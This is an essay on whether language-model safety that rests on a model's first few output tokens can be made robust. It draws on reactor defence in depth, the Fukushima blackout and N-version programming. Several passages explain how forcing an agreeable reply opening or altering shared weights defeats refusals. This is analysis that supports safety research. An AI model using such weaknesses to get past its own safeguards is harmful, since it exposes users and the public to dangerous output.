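# Shallow and deep defence: can language-model safety that rests on a few output tokens be made robust?

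## How a refusal is generated, and how engineers count layers

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Companies that release these models as assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with a burglary or a weapon, and some users look for ways around the refusal. Research published since 2024 attributes much of the models' vulnerability to safety training that, in several models, changed the opening of a reply but left the rest nearly unchanged. Researchers call this shallow alignment. Deep alignment would persist further into the reply, so that a model that had started to give a harmful answer could still switch to a refusal.

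Because safeguards sometimes fail, engineers of reactors, aircraft and particle accelerators have long used several, so that one catches what another lets through. This approach, called defence in depth, works only if the safeguards do not all fail at once. Applying it to a language model requires knowing how many safeguards the model has and how many of them a single fault would defeat.

### One token at a time

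A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a request x and any tokens already in the reply, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software then picks one, either by always taking the most likely token or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. A token's decoding position is its place in the reply, counted from the first token the model writes.

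The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

P(reply | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor after the first depends on the tokens before it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe the network's input as one undifferentiated sequence of the operator's instructions, the user's words and any retrieved documents. Each token of the reply is added to the end of that sequence. Standard generation never erases a token, so the fourth token depends on an unlucky third token just as it does on the rest of the text.

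The opening of a reply can strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time and with agreement 2% of the time. The rest of the reply is harmful 1% of the time after a refusal and 70% of the time after agreement. The overall rate of harmful replies is then 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.70, or about 2.4%, so a tester who counts only finished replies sees a fairly safe model. If something forces the model to open with agreement, the rate rises to 70%, even though the network has not changed.

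Developers first train a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. This model can write a refusal, since refusals occur in ordinary prose, but it has little tendency to write one just because a request is dangerous. Safety training then adjusts the same weights, the numbers inside the network, to produce the aligned model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, and developers use a score based on people's judgements to adjust the weights in favour of better answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The aligned model's refusals tend to begin with a stock phrase, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize",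 called the refusal prefix.

To find out where in a reply the training took effect, researchers give the base model and the aligned model the same request and the same first tokens of an answer, then compare the probabilities the two assign to the next token. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln[P(v) / Q(v)],

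where the sum runs over every possible token v. The divergence is zero when the distributions agree exactly, and it grows as P puts weight on tokens to which Q gives little. Take a vocabulary of only two tokens, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an agreeable answer. If the aligned model gives them 90% and 10%, and the base model 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 4.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.125, about 1.15. At a later position the two models might give 50% and 50% against 45% and 55%, and the divergence there would be 0.005. The order matters: swapping the models in the first case gives 1.36.

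Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made this comparison at each token position in Llama-2 and Gemma, two families of openly released models, and found that the divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens. A large divergence shows that training changed the model at that position, but not whether the change made the model safer. Finding that out requires counting harmful replies. When someone is trying to defeat the safeguards, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply is called the attack success rate.

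### Parallel layers and links in a chain

A layer is one of several safeguards, each of which could stop the harm alone. Engineers call such safeguards parallel, even if they run one after another, because harm gets through only if all of them fail. If the first layer misses a fraction p₁ of dangerous cases, the second misses p₂, and the failures are independent, both miss a fraction p₁ × p₂. Two such layers that each miss 10% of cases together miss 1%. The same rule covers any number of layers. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, applies it to protection at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, taking the chance that a hazardous sequence would run its course without protection and multiplying it by each barrier's chance of failing when needed. Darapaneni and colleagues do the same for a language model with illustrative figures. If the model refuses 60% of attacks, an input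 filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%, then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of attacks get through.

A chain works the opposite way, because it fails if any link breaks. Two independent links that each break 10% of the time make a chain that breaks 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19% of the time. With ten independent links at 1% each, the figure is 9.6%. An extra part makes a parallel arrangement more reliable but a chain less reliable, so its effect depends on how it connects to the rest.

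Most real systems mix the two. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) gives the example of an emergency water supply with two discharge lines that draw from one tank through a common intake, with a check valve in each line and another in the intake. If one discharge valve sticks, the other line still delivers water, but if the intake valve sticks, neither line does. The intake valve is therefore a single point of failure, a part whose failure alone defeats the whole system. Suppose each line has a 10% chance of failing and the intake has a 2% chance. The supply then fails with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or almost 3%. A third line would reduce this to 2.1%, but no number of additional lines could bring it below 2%.

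Parallel layers also increase false alarms, because any layer that can stop a harmful request alone can also stop a harmless one alone. Two independent filters that each block 2% of harmless requests will together block about 4% of them. In language models, blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal. Sakharov notes a similar problem in accelerators, where too many spurious shutdowns make a machine inefficient and may hide genuine faults.

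### Failing together

Redundancy means having several layers. Diversity means having layers that work in different ways, which is harder to achieve because it usually requires a second technology and people who understand it. Neither guarantees that the layers are independent. Sakharov points out that a developing fault at the Large Hadron Collider can show up in the electrical supply, in the path of the beam or in stray particles striking the equipment. The monitors for these signals work in different ways, yet several of them may depend on the same equipment for dumping the beam.

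A common-cause failure occurs when several layers fail from one shared cause. The Commission's definition requires the failures to happen at the same time or close together, and it excludes cascades, in which one broken part breaks the next. O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* gives the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a three-engined aircraft flying from Miami to the Bahamas. All three engines lost oil and failed because seals were missing. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* divides a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic fault, here a missing seal. The coupling factor is whatever the parts have in common that exposes all of them to that fault, such as shared design, software, maintenance staff or procedures. Engineers can reduce the risk by making the fault rarer or by separating the components it would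 reach.

An exercise by Zio (2025), a reliability engineer at the Politecnico di Milano, shows how badly a shared cause of failure can upset the product rule. Each component fails 20% of the time, and the designer wants a system whose probability of failure is below 10⁻¹⁰. Under the product rule, fourteen components in parallel fail with probability 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and adding a fifteenth meets the target. Zio then adds the power supply that feeds them all, which fails with probability 10⁻⁵. The system now fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, some 300,000 times the figure calculated for the fifteen components alone. Eight components in parallel are already more reliable than the supply, so the other seven make the system barely more reliable.

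A power supply is easy to find on a diagram. Often the dependence is harder to locate and engineers can only measure it, as a correlation between failures. The correlation of two yes-or-no events is their joint probability minus the product of their separate probabilities, divided by the product of their standard deviations, and an event with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the rearranged form to safeguards around a language model:

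P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation. At φ = 0 the second term is zero and the formula reduces to the product rule. With two layers that each miss 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a φ of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, more than five times the rate for independent layers. At φ = 1 the layers always miss the same cases, so the joint rate is 10%, the same as for one layer alone.

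A correlated layer can still be worth having, and Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that a further layer helps whenever it blocks anything the first admits. At 5.5%, the second layer has nearly halved what the first let through. But correlation rules out the very low failure rates that the product rule predicts, and the proportional difference is largest when the individual layers are good. For two layers that each miss one case in a thousand, the product rule gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. A φ of only 0.1 raises that about a hundredfold.

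φ is also harder to interpret when the layers differ in strength, because it can reach 1 only when their miss rates are equal. Suppose one layer misses 10% and the other 1%, and the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses. The overlap is as large as it can be, yet φ is only 0.30. A modest correlation between unequal layers may therefore mean that the weaker one adds nothing.

### The beta-factor model

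Reliability engineers had a rougher tool for the same problem decades earlier. It goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*, and Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the commonest approach across industries. The beta-factor model splits each layer's failures into two portions. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that strike every layer at once, and the remaining 1 − β is independent. For two layers that each fail with probability p,

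P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared portion contributes 0.001 and the independent portion 0.000081. The sum is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 under the product rule. Adding more identical layers reduces only the independent portion, so the total never falls below 0.001.

| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
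| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010007 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00100001 |

The right-hand column levels off at βp. Jones (2025), in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, explains that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure probability below the probability of the common cause. Jones reports that common-cause failures are typically a tenth of all failures, which gives a β of 0.1, and finds that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

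Other estimates of β are lower. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 sets β with a checklist of 37 questions, which gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors and final devices such as valves, and 0.5% to 5% for the logic that connects them. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary. But even a β of 1% roughly doubles the joint rate in the example, from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

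For failures this rare, β and φ are nearly equal; the two-layer example with β = 0.1 has a φ of 0.099. But they rest on different assumptions. The identity with φ holds exactly for any two layers that face the same input, regardless of why they fail. The beta-factor model is a simplification that Fleming's successors apply mostly to identical components, and it assumes that a shared cause makes every layer fail.

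Both formulas also take the miss rates as given. This is reasonable for pumps, because the difficult conditions they face arise by accident. An adaptive attacker, who knows the safeguards and searches for ways to defeat them, chooses those conditions deliberately, so a miss rate or correlation measured against one attacker may not hold against another.

### Counting the positions in a reply

A reply of 300 tokens has 300 decoding positions, and the model could in principle switch to a refusal at any of them. Counting each position as a layer makes the defence look very strong. If the model had an independent 5% chance of switching at each position, a harmful answer would continue through 100 positions without a refusal only about 0.6% of the time.

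The generating loop rules out that independence. Every later position has the opening in its input, and the same weights compute them all, so in Rausand and Lundteigen's terms the positions share the same design and the same software. An agreeable opening may lower the chance of refusal at every position after it, much as a stuck intake valve starves both lines. Safeguards added from outside are not automatically independent either, because they all wrap the same network, as Alotaibi and Ahmed observe.

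Still, later positions can add protection even if they depend on the opening, just as a second filter can still help at a φ of 0.5. The figure that matters is how often the rest of the response goes wrong once the opening has, which was 70% in the invented model above. Training can probably change this rate, since *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training scheme whose effect stays strong well past the opening. This leaves open whether decoding positions are separate layers or parts of one.

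## Nuclear power: five levels of defence and the flood at Fukushima Daiichi

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide which safeguards count as separate, because some of a power station's safety devices share a building, a power supply or a crew. Reactor safety doctrine sorts safeguards into levels and requires each level to work even if the earlier ones have failed. In March 2011, a single flood disabled several levels within minutes at Fukushima Daiichi, on the Japanese coast.

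### From three levels to five

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convenes a panel of experts called the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG). In its report INSAG-3 (1988), the panel described defence in depth as "layers of overlapping provisions", so that if one provision failed, others would make up for it before anyone came to harm. The panel gave a fuller account in INSAG-10, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

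Early designers worked with three levels: generous margins, control systems that corrected abnormal operation, and safety systems for a fixed list of possible accidents. In 1979, a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in the United States. Studies of severe accidents showed that substantial time usually passes after the first fault before core damage becomes unavoidable, which gives trained staff a chance to intervene. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 drew attention to contamination beyond the plant and to emergency planning. By the time of INSAG-10, the scheme had five levels.

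Level 1 prevents deviations from normal operation. It covers the choice of site, design margins, materials, maintenance and training. Level 2 detects and corrects deviations that still occur, for example with automatic controls on the reactor's power, pressure and temperature. Level 3 contains design-basis accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, which designers assumed might happen and built the plant to withstand. Level 4 limits severe accidents that exceed those assumptions. Operators use whatever equipment still works to cool the fuel and protect the containment, the strong enclosure around the reactor. Level 5 limits harm off site after radioactive material has escaped, through sheltering, evacuation and controls on food.

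Some accidents skip levels. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud point out in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* that a ruptured pipe leads straight to Level 3. If the steel vessel that holds the core ruptured, there might be no later level able to cope. The vessel is then a single point of failure, so engineers strengthen the vessel itself. INSAG-10 lists careful choice of materials, extra margins and periodic inspection as ways to do this. British engineers call the resulting standard "incredibility of failure". Defence in depth therefore already has an accepted exception for parts that cannot be backed up, but it requires far stronger evidence about the part itself.

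### Levels and barriers

Descriptions of reactor safety often mention a series of physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public. In a water-cooled reactor these are usually the fuel, its metal cladding, the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment. The levels of defence, by contrast, are the equipment, procedures and people that keep these barriers intact. The IAEA's panel adopted them because the barriers would otherwise have nothing to protect them.

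One barrier can serve several levels. The containment, for instance, matters in both design-basis and severe accidents. The barriers also do not fail independently. Veneau and colleagues, who work for the French electricity company EDF, note that a break in the coolant system can damage the cladding, and that an earthquake puts a load on all four barriers at once.

### Why independence is never complete

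The IAEA's panel defined the aim of independence as preventing a failure at one level, or even a combination of failures at several levels, from spreading to later levels. Besides using redundancy and diversity, designers can physically separate equipment. Poulat (2013), in *Successive evolutions of the Defence in depth concept*, explains that separation stops a fire, flood or breakdown from spreading, whereas diversity works better against hidden design or manufacturing faults, including software faults. For example, putting two identical pumps in separate rooms can keep a fire from disabling both, but both could still fail because of the same bearing defect.

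Independence also makes safety easier to measure. The panel's target for future plants was severe core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation, which is too rare to check by observing a single plant. But if three independent levels each fail once in a hundred demands, all three fail on the same demand only once in a million, and engineers can check a rate of one in a hundred from ordinary operating experience. If there are fewer levels, or they share parts, each must meet a much stricter requirement, and the data to support it are scarce and uncertain.

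Even so, the IAEA's design rules require independence only "as far as is practicable". The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) says full independence is unachievable because levels may face the same hazards, some important equipment has to serve more than one level, and people work across all of them. It also lists 53 safety principles by the levels they affect. Only nine belong to a single level, while 26 apply to all of Levels 1 to 4. One of the 26 is quality in manufacture and construction, so poor workmanship could weaken four levels together. These are counts of principles, not equipment, and they don't measure how likely the levels are to fail together.

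Veneau and colleagues argue that giving every level its own cooling and ventilation would make a plant much more complex without an obvious gain in safety. Equipment that runs continuously also tends to be more reliable than standby equipment, which is a reason to use a normal cooling system in accidents too. Designers may not be able to give each level a different kind of equipment, because current designs have two or at most three types of electronic control platform for all the levels. Poulat, then a safety officer at the IAEA, acknowledged that it was unclear how independent designers should make the levels.

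In its 1996 report, the IAEA's panel had also warned that fire, flooding or an earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it, as later happened at Fukushima Daiichi. The panel called for special precautions against such hazards.

### From the earthquake to the blackout

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. The power station had six boiling-water reactors, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, Units 1 to 3 were running and Units 4 to 6 were out of service for refuelling and maintenance. Sensors detected the shaking and triggered an automatic shutdown, which stopped the nuclear chain reaction. But the fuel kept giving off heat from radioactive decay, and most of the systems that removed this heat needed electricity to run or be controlled.

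The shaking also damaged the power lines and switching equipment that connected the plant to the grid, so all outside power failed. Level 1 is meant to prevent such departures from normal operation. The emergency diesel generators started automatically in all six units, and the reactor cooling systems worked as designed. For about fifty minutes, the later levels made up for the loss of outside power.

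The first tsunami wave arrived about forty minutes after the earthquake. It reached 4 or 5 metres, and the seawalls, built for a maximum of 5.5 metres, held it back. About ten minutes later a second wave reached 14 or 15 metres, went over the walls and flooded the site.

The plant had thirteen diesel generators, two for each unit and a third for Unit 6. Ten needed seawater for cooling. The other three, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, used air. A generator also needs switchgear, the panels and circuit breakers that pass its current to pumps and instruments. TEPCO's *Additional examination of station black-out due to tsunami* gives the positions of most of this equipment, and the IAEA's report gives the rest.

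| Equipment | Where it stood | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater pumps | In the open near the shore, 4 m above the plant's reference sea level | Flooded, which ended cooling for the ten water-cooled generators |
| Both generators of Units 1 and 3, and one of Unit 2's | Turbine-building basements | Lost within minutes |
| Both generators of Unit 5 | Turbine-building basement | Lost within minutes, though they bore no flood marks |
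| Main emergency switchgear of Units 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Ground floor at Unit 1, basements at the others | Lost within minutes |
| Air-cooled generators of Units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of a shared fuel-storage building | Apparently undamaged, but water ruined their switchgear in the basement |
| Air-cooled generator of Unit 6 | A separate building at a higher elevation | Kept running |

Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating current, which drives the large pumps. Only Unit 6 kept a working generator, because it was cooled by air instead of seawater and the flood did not reach it or its electrical connections. Either advantage alone would probably not have been enough. A water-cooled generator in the same high building would have lost its cooling when the seawater pumps flooded. Units 2 and 4 also had air-cooled generators, but the flood reached their switchgear in a basement.

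The product rule would have badly underestimated the risk of losing all the generators at once. If each of the ten at Units 1 to 5 had an independent 2% chance of failing when needed (an invented figure), the chance of all ten failing together would be about one in 10¹⁷. The real chance was at least that of a wave high enough to flood the pumps and switchgear. The beta-factor model includes a term for shared causes, but someone still has to estimate how common they are.

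TEPCO had estimates of the tsunami's height before the accident. The original design assumed a sea level of 3.1 metres, based on a 1960 tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile. In 2009 the company calculated a maximum of 6.1 metres and raised some pump motors. A trial calculation made between 2007 and 2009, using a different model of where earthquakes might occur, produced a wave of around 15 metres, almost exactly the height of the one that arrived. TEPCO and the regulator decided the question needed more study, and the IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures. The dependence between the generators was visible on the plant's drawings, and the trial calculation had already produced a wave high enough to expose it.

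### Did the earthquake cause the blackout?

Some experts have argued that the shaking, rather than the water, destroyed the emergency power supply. If so, flood protection would have been the wrong remedy. TEPCO tested the idea by comparing when each piece of equipment failed with how far the water had to travel to reach it. The seawater pumps failed first, and equipment farther along the water's path generally failed later. No aftershock occurred when the equipment failed.

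The exceptions to this pattern have plausible explanations. At Unit 1, workers had left a protective door open when they evacuated, so water entered quickly and the equipment failed early. At Unit 2, one generator's breaker opened at about 15:37:40, roughly a minute after the nearby seawater pumps appear to have overloaded. This timing fits a safety circuit that disconnects the generator 60 seconds after its cooling pump stops.

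The evidence favours the flood as the common cause. TEPCO had an interest in the outcome because it was responsible for the plant, and Unit 1's recorder took only one reading a minute. But the Science Council of Japan (2017) also concluded that the earthquake caused no significant failure of the cooling pipes. It estimated that the water reached Unit 1 at about 15:36:47, and TEPCO's last reading there, at 15:36:59, still showed voltage from both generators.

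### How the remaining levels failed

Batteries should have kept the instruments and controls working during a blackout. The plant's designers had allowed for eight hours without alternating current. But the flood reached the batteries or their connections in Units 1, 2 and 4, and those units also lost direct current within 10 to 15 minutes. Operators in the control room could no longer read the water level or pressure in the Unit 1 and 2 reactors.

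Unit 1 had a cooling system, the isolation condenser, that returned water to the reactor by gravity and so needed no pump. Following normal procedure, operators had paused it just before the tsunami arrived to avoid cooling the reactor too fast. They later tried to restart it without success. Valves inside the containment had probably closed, as they were designed to do when they lost control power. The condenser therefore depended on electricity for its valves, even though it needed no pump. Damage to the core began about four to five hours after the tsunami.

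The other two reactors lasted longer because they had pumps driven by steam from the reactor. Unit 2's pump was designed to run for at least four hours and ran for about 68, without battery power or anyone controlling it. Unit 3's batteries lasted about two days, and its operators used two steam-driven systems in turn. These systems provided real diversity because they ran on the reactor's heat, but they only postponed the damage. Unit 3's core began to melt about 43 hours after the tsunami, and Unit 2's after about 76.

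At Level 4, operators prepared fire engines and low-pressure pumps to inject water. This equipment could work only if the pressure in the reactor fell below about 8 bar, and at Unit 1 it was close to 70. To lower the pressure, operators had to open relief valves, which needed the control power that the flood had cut off. At Unit 3, staff eventually opened them with batteries collected from cars. The emergency measures used a different source of water but depended on the same electricity as the systems they were meant to replace.

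The IAEA concluded that the flood had caused common-cause failures at the first three levels at once and had left the means for the fourth unavailable. Only Level 5 remained. The government ordered people to evacuate, eventually from within 20 kilometres of the plant, but damage across the region slowed the delivery of help to the site.

Equipment shared between units can spread a failure, but it can also let one unit use another's working parts, and both happened at Fukushima Daiichi. Hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through a shared ventilation system into Unit 4, whose reactor contained no fuel, and exploded there. A power cable between Units 5 and 6 let workers connect Unit 5 to Unit 6's surviving generator after about 16.5 hours, and both units cooled down safely. TEPCO had installed such cables only between neighbouring pairs of units, so that generator could not supply Units 1 to 4.

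### What changed in the standards

The IAEA kept the five levels after the accident but tightened its requirements for them. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and rules that took effect in 2013 strengthened protection against losing all safety functions at once. Internationally, designers now have to plan for some accidents that earlier generations considered beyond the design. These accidents, which the IAEA calls design extension conditions, include combinations of failures and may or may not involve melting fuel.

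These conditions blur the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. The IAEA's assessment method allows two ways to draw it. One splits Level 3 into 3a, for traditional design-basis accidents, and 3b, for more complex accidents in which the core stays intact. Level 4 then begins when fuel melts. The other puts everything beyond the traditional design basis in Level 4. Under both, equipment meant for a melting core should be independent, as far as practicable, of the safety systems that would have to fail before anyone needed it. This requirement addresses the weakness at Unit 1, where low-pressure water was useless without the plant's own control power.

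To check a plant, assessors use diagrams called objective trees. The top of each tree shows one level of defence and the barriers it should protect. The levels below show the safety functions that protect those barriers, the challenges to each function, the mechanisms that could produce those challenges, and the provisions that prevent each mechanism. For example, one mechanism is a control rod moving out of the core by mistake, which increases the nuclear reaction. The provisions against it include monitoring the rod's position, limiting its speed and a fast shutdown system. Assessors start from the bottom of the tree, compare the listed provisions with those in the plant, and judge whether the gaps matter.

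An objective tree can reveal a missing safeguard, but it does not show how likely the safeguards are to fail together, so the IAEA recommends using probabilistic studies alongside it. A tree also does not ensure that anyone acts on what it contains. TEPCO's trial calculation had identified a 15-metre wave before the accident, but the company did not move the generators.

Small modular reactors, compact units that an operator may install in groups, raise the same problem at the scale of a whole site. In INSAG-28, *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the IAEA's advisory panel confirmed that the five levels apply to them. Many of these reactors hold less radioactive material than large plants and rely more on natural processes for cooling, and some designers claim about a tenth of the risk of core damage. But several modules may share a control room, a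 reactor pool or a pool for used fuel, and one external event may strike them all. If planners size the emergency zone for a release from one module, the zone could be too small for a common-cause failure of two. The panel therefore asks for an analysis of the whole site and warns designers against treating any level as optional.

### The objection from nuclear security

Reactors also need guards, fences, alarms and locked doors to protect them from people who intend to cause harm. In *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, Gregoire argues that barriers against an intruder serve to detect or delay, and that neither helps without a response, so these measures are not a textbook case of defence in depth. An alarm alerts the guards that someone has entered, and a locked door gives them time to arrive. If the guards do not come, the intruder can eventually get through any number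 of doors.

Detection, delay and response must therefore all work to stop an intruder, which makes the guards a single point of failure, like the intake valve in the emergency water supply. If the guards fail to arrive in time 5% of the time, intruders succeed at least that often, however many rings of sensors surround the site.

Gregoire considers extra fences and sensors useful because they add redundancy within one function, but they are not independent levels in the sense that nuclear safety requires. The proposed alternative gives security its own objectives and means at each of the five levels, for both physical and computer security. This would add measures well beyond the fence line, such as evacuating a town, which does not depend on guards reaching a door in time. It would not guarantee independence between the levels, for the same reasons that the levels of reactor safety never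 achieve it.

The water at Fukushima Daiichi reached the switchgear because the switchgear happened to be in its path. An adaptive attacker, such as a saboteur who had studied the plant's drawings, could target the switchgear deliberately, so a part shared by several defences is dangerous even if it rarely fails on its own.

The number of layers a plant has therefore depends on the threat. Unit 3 had two generators to protect against the mechanical breakdown of one, and Unit 6 had three, but against the flood Unit 3 had none and Unit 6 had one. The decoding positions in a language model's reply likewise need to be counted separately for each thing that could defeat them. After one unlucky token, the model may still be able to refuse at a later position, but it may have no such chance after someone has altered the weights that all the positions share.

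## Twenty-seven versions of one program: do separately built layers fail separately?

A program fails because someone made a mistake while writing it, and every copy repeats that mistake. To guard against such mistakes, engineers need a second version written by different people.

### Several programs and a vote

Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed N-version programming from the late 1970s. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. A group of three can tolerate one wrong version but not two.

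Separately built layers are attractive because, if they fail independently, the probability that they fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider three versions of a program that run once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the group's probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

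Engineers were relying on separately written programs before anyone had properly tested whether such programs fail independently. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and a railway system around Gothenburg turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes both systems and reports the first large experiment designed to test that assumption.

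### The experiment

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, gave their students a specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results: a 15-by-15 grid, a list of fifteen and the launch decision. An earlier team had used the problem, which let Knight and Leveson remove ambiguities from the specification.

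Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a version of the program in Pascal. They received fifteen sample inputs with the correct answers and were told not to discuss the work. Each finished program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

The 27 versions then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They estimated that a million tests corresponded to about twenty years of use, if unusual radar events arrived every ten minutes.

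Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1% of the total. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two of those, eight did.

To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, Knight and Leveson started from each version's own failure rate, pᵢ. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Subtracting this and the probability of exactly one failure from 1 leaves P, the probability of two or more. Over n inputs, the expected number of joint failures is nP, which comes to about 126 for these programs. The test statistic expresses the gap between this and the observed number K in standard deviations:

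z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

A value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The result was 100.51.

Dependence varied greatly between pairs of versions. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. φ for the pair is only about 0.59 because version 20 also failed on 613 other inputs, but version 20 would still have been useless as a backup for version 8. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a Virginia version.

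Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the program's precision was limited. When checking whether three points lay on a line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of the problem, not the specification. When they asked the student programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were very similar.

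### Objections to the experiment

Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. They argued that students working without a prescribed method had not done N-version programming, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier study by Kelly, though Knight and Leveson acknowledged that Kelly's test cases might have been unusually hard.

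The critics also cited a UCLA study in which six teams each used a different programming language. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that the published UCLA results did not include a test of independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

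The evidence supports Knight and Leveson on the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently. A later NASA study of twenty programs, whose team included Kelly, also found that they did not. Nobody had tested whether professionals would share fewer mistakes than students, so that question remained open. However, one participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

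*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a more serious problem, which comes from the task rather than the programmers. The launch program joins many of its conditions with a logical OR. If one condition is true, the combined answer is true whatever the others are, so an error in another condition stays hidden. Errors become visible only on certain inputs, which are the same for every version. Suppose two versions each miscalculate a condition on 1% of inputs, independently, but an error can affect the output on only one input in ten. Each version then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both visibly fail together on 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the rate the product rule gives.

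Bishop estimates that masking could increase joint failures in the launch problem tenfold or even a hundredfold, enough to explain the overall excess. It does not explain versions 8 and 20, which failed together about a thousand times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The NASA programs left little scope for masking, yet a voting group of three was still only about four times as reliable as a single program.

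### Some inputs are harder for everyone

Masking is a special case of a more general explanation that two NASA researchers had already published. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. This is in effect the input's difficulty. If a customer picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so on any single input their failures are independent. Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

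P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the product rule. A variance cannot be negative, so the product rule is correct only if every input is equally hard and is otherwise too optimistic.

Suppose that 99% of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while 10% of programs fail on each of the remaining 1%. A typical program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. The product rule predicts that two programs fail together on one input in a million, but they actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000. This happens even though the programmers have not copied from each other, because if one program fails, the input must be hard, and the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

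Voting has the same problem. In this example, a group of three programs gives a wrong majority on 2.8 inputs in 10,000, compared with ten for a single program. If the programs failed independently, the figure would be 0.03.

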